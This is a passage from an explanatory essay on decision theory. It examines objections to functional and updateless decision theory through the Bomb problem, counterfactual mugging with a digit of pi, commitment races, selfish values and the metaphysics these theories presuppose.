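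This weakens the defence of taking Left in Bomb. Since a slight doubt about the predictor is enough to favour Right, an agent who starts from beliefs she held will probably take Right. Left is the better choice on an idealised prior that takes the predictor's error rate as given. But the agent never held that prior, so a defender of Left can't recommend it as a way for her to stay consistent with her past self.

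### What Bomb leaves out

Demski requires a decision problem to come with a construction, a definite procedure for putting agents into it. This might settle how far back the prior should go. The agent would use the probabilities that apply when the procedure begins.

In Bomb, MacAskill supplies most of a construction. He says that the predictor simulated the agent, and he gives the condition under which she planted a bomb and her overall error rate. But that rate doesn't determine how often she was wrong about people who would take Left.

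A predictor who forecasts "Right" for everybody would have exactly the error rate that MacAskill gives if only one person in a trillion trillion would take Left, yet everyone who would take Left would find a bomb there. An updateless agent who knew the predictor worked this way would take Right. MacAskill's predictor runs simulations, but they could fail in the same way if they left out whatever makes a few people choose Left.

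The usual answer requires the added assumption that the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of people. This is a natural reading, and MacAskill seems to share it, since he agrees that FDT recommends Left. So the defender isn't inventing the assumption, although the text of the problem doesn't fully determine it.

However, the requirement is less neutral than it looks. Demski wants a procedure that predictably puts agents into the situation, and no procedure can do this if the predictor is accurate and the agent would take Left. A critic could ensure that she faced a bomb by planting one regardless of what she would do. But then the bomb's presence would not depend on her choice, and an updateless agent who knew this would take Right.

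Demski also considers how to write Bomb in the statistician Leonard Savage's standard framework, which lists acts, possible states of the world and outcomes. The agent should take Right if the only state is "bomb in Left", but Left if the states include the predictor's possible errors. The framework allows either list of states. The agent can use a construction to calculate from the earlier point, but a critic can still ask why she should start there.

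### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

A mathematical fact could replace the coin in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega picks a distant digit of pi that neither it nor the agent has calculated. Odd counts as tails and even as heads, with the same stakes. The digit turns out to be odd.

Before anyone did the calculation, the agent thought odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying was worth $4,950. If that is a good reason to ignore the result of a coin toss, it seems an equally good reason to ignore the result of a calculation. Extending updatelessness to calculations in this way is called logical updatelessness.

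Dai's own theories don't go this far. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a 2026 post by Schmied, he says that the first versions of UDT do update on logical facts. He tried to change this in UDT 2 but does not find the result very satisfying.

One difficulty is deciding how much mathematics the agent should forget. She needs arithmetic to work out that paying is worth $4,950, so she can't forget all of it. But forgetting only the one digit isn't enough, because if she remembers the sum of the first million digits and all the other digits in that sum, she can recover the missing one by subtraction. She would have to forget enough that she couldn't derive the digit, while keeping enough to evaluate her policies.

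Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every logical truth probability 1. MacAskill mentions this as an objection to FDT's counterfactuals. Demski replies that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted, answers much of it. But those probabilities change as the calculation continues. An agent might give "odd" 50% after a minute and 100% after an hour, so she still has to choose which of these probabilities to use in her prior.

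Using a digit instead of a coin also creates a difficulty for Omega. If a coin lands heads, Omega can simulate the agent seeing tails, and nothing she knows contradicts it. If the digit is even, Omega has to work out what she would do on finding it odd, but the simulated agent can calculate the digit herself, find that it is even, and conclude that she is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to falsify her calculation without disturbing the rest of her reasoning, and nobody has a principled way to separate the two. The researcher Martín Soto discusses this problem in a 2023 draft, which a commenter on Schmied's post cites.

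Schmied suggests treating the result of a calculation as an experience that might be mistaken. This is sensible, but it gives the agent little reason to pay. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that she has miscalculated, the possible prize adds only one cent to the expected value of paying $100. To justify paying, she would have to go back to the 50% probability she assigned before calculating.

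Bomb does not require logical updatelessness if the predictor's mistakes are treated as ordinary chance events, like coin tosses. The wider theory is harder to defend because prior-optimality, the standard that best answers the hindsight objection, is least clear in the cases that FDT was designed to handle. Demski explains that the 2017 paper did not adopt this standard because it concentrated on examples where logical uncertainty makes "expected utility according to the prior" unclear.

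### Deciding before learning

Soto wrote *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) in response to the claim that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. He argues that agents face a trade-off, because learning a fact helps them act well but can stop them from keeping to a policy that was valuable because they didn't know the fact.

Suppose the agent expects to play Omega's game with the digit of pi and also to enter a quiz that asks whether the same digit is odd or even. Suppose too that knowing the answer would make her refuse Omega, which would lose her $4,950 in expectation, judged on the prior. If the quiz prize is $20,000, knowing the answer gains her $10,000 over guessing, so she should calculate the digit. If the prize is $5,000, knowing the answer gains her only $2,500, so she should not calculate it.

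The agent can solve this by using the digit in the quiz and ignoring it when Omega asks for money, provided she can list both uses beforehand, just as an updateless agent can plan to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Soto's point is about situations the agent has not foreseen, where she needs a procedure for deciding which facts to use. If the procedure depends on what she has learned, it may lead her to refuse Omega, and if it doesn't, she has fixed her policy without using that knowledge.

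The trade-off becomes dangerous when several agents try to commit first. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. If only one yields, she loses 1 and the other gains 3. If both yield, neither gains or loses anything. If both go straight, each loses 20. A driver who waits to see what her opponent does will yield if the opponent has locked her own steering wheel, which gives the opponent a reason to lock it.

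An updateless driver can avoid this by fixing her policy first. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that her opponent will yield, going straight has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7, and yielding can't earn her more than 0. But if her opponent reasons the same way, both go straight and each loses 20. Each driver chose the best policy given her prior, but would have done better to yield once she saw that the other had committed.

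Thinking about the opponent can be as risky as watching her. A driver who works out that her opponent will go straight has a reason to yield, so she is tempted to commit before thinking much. Soto quotes Demski's description of two updateless agents in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai adds that such races take place in "logical time", where the order depends on who has worked out whose reasoning rather than on clock time.

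In the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto considers the reply that a good prior would already allow for its own ignorance. He agrees that this helps but says "eventually your prior needs to end", long before an agent knows enough to commit herself permanently. Another participant thinks updatelessness would cure this kind of mistake. Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected utility on a given prior. But he expects, though he has not measured it, that such agents will do worse on average in complex environments because they get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate.

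An agent can update on some facts and not others. One agent could ignore coin tosses but use arithmetic, another could do the reverse, and neither would be more updateless than the other. Soto took up such intermediate theories in a follow-up post, *The lattice of partial updatelessness*. They avoid some of the problems of updating on everything or nothing, but each needs a reason for its choice of facts.

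This affects blackmail but not Bomb, where the predictor is dead and the agent will never meet anyone else. Refusing deters a blackmailer who forecasts the victim's answer and responds to it, but not one who has already committed to threatening everybody. If Schwarz's victim values avoiding ruin at $1,000,000, paying the $1 is better on the prior whenever the chance of meeting a committed blackmailer exceeds one in a million. Her refusal then depends on an estimate of how other people make commitments, which she might have improved by updating on the letter she received.

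### Selfish values and other open problems

Dai originated UDT, but he is no longer sure it is on the right track. He thinks MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance.

Indexical values are the problem on Dai's list that bears most directly on Bomb. He uses the term for a preference for *me* over an exact copy of me, which UDT's utilities can't express. Dai describes such values as not reflectively consistent. In the ice cream example, a selfish person's wishes change as soon as she is copied.

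A commenter on MacAskill's critique argues that even a selfish person in Bomb would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes, when she could be either the real agent or the simulation. Dai agrees, but points out that she made no such commitment. He sees no answer to her claim that taking Right is now rational given her selfish values, unless someone can show that those values are mistaken.

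The commenter then suggests that she could adopt UDT at that moment, with a utility function that counts only copies who have already seen the bomb. She would take Right and be updateless from then on. Dai replies that she would no longer be selfish in the original sense, because she would care about a class of people defined by what they had seen, which might seem alien to her.

This seriously limits the updateless answer to the hindsight objection. The objection is most persuasive when the person in front of the bomb cares about her own survival. UDT can't represent that concern as she feels it, so it can recommend an action to her only after replacing her values with others.

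Another of his problems challenges the claim that updateless agents do better. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and her partner gets 0.

- A UDT agent who cooperates gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. If all of them defected, they would get 1, so they cooperate.
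- A CDT agent defects and gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

CDT agents do better as long as they are rare and nobody can identify them. Dai asks what this implies but gives no answer. It shows that a UDT agent's best policy can leave her poorer than neighbours who ignore it. That doesn't mean she should defect, because the others who reason as she does would defect too.

### Does the theory need a metaphysics?

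Schmied argues that the dispute about hindsight is really about what exists. He asks the reader to imagine an AI system that someone blackmails as soon as it is switched on. A near-perfect predictor demands $100 and would not have bothered if it had expected a refusal. The system has had no time to modify itself or make a commitment, so the usual arguments about useful dispositions don't apply. Schmied sees three ways to make sense of refusing:

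- Other branches of reality exist, and a policy of refusing protects the agent's counterparts there.
- Refusing makes the situation she seems to be in impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- She may be the abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens, and not the physical system that receives the threat.

All three are claims about reality that most people don't already accept, and Schmied complains that FDT's defenders leave them unstated. He is sympathetic to the claims, and later in *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes this post, he argues that the metaphysics FDT needs is true. He cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as having explored the second view, and quotes Soares agreeing that "flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a fair objection to his own position.

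FDT may not be the only decision theory that needs assumptions of this kind. *Diagnostic Preliminaries to Applying a Decision Theory* (2014) argues that no decision theory can yield a verdict without assumptions about what is free to vary in the situation. A CDT agent also imagines acts that she will not perform. Schmied answers that she could make any of those acts real by choosing it, whereas an FDT agent considers making her own observed situation impossible. That difference is real, and it is close to the point of the hindsight objection.

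A defender might say that the agent cares how her policy does across all the possibilities, whether or not they exist. Schmied dismisses this as a formal trick, because he thinks people care only about things they believe, at some level, to be real. In his original post, Dai suggested that all mathematical structures might exist physically, an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark, but he also allowed that an agent could have preferences about them directly. He thinks neither idea is much help with the digit of pi. One can believe that every possible world exists, but it seems to make no sense to say that an impossible world exists, such as one where the digit is even.

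In Bomb, what taking Left means depends on whether the other branches are real. If they are, the agent who burns has about a trillion trillion counterparts who each save $100 by having the same policy. Taking Left is then a sacrifice for them, and an agent who cares about them as much as herself has a reason to make it. If the branches are not real, she burns for people who never existed. If they are real but she cares only about herself, she should pay the $100.
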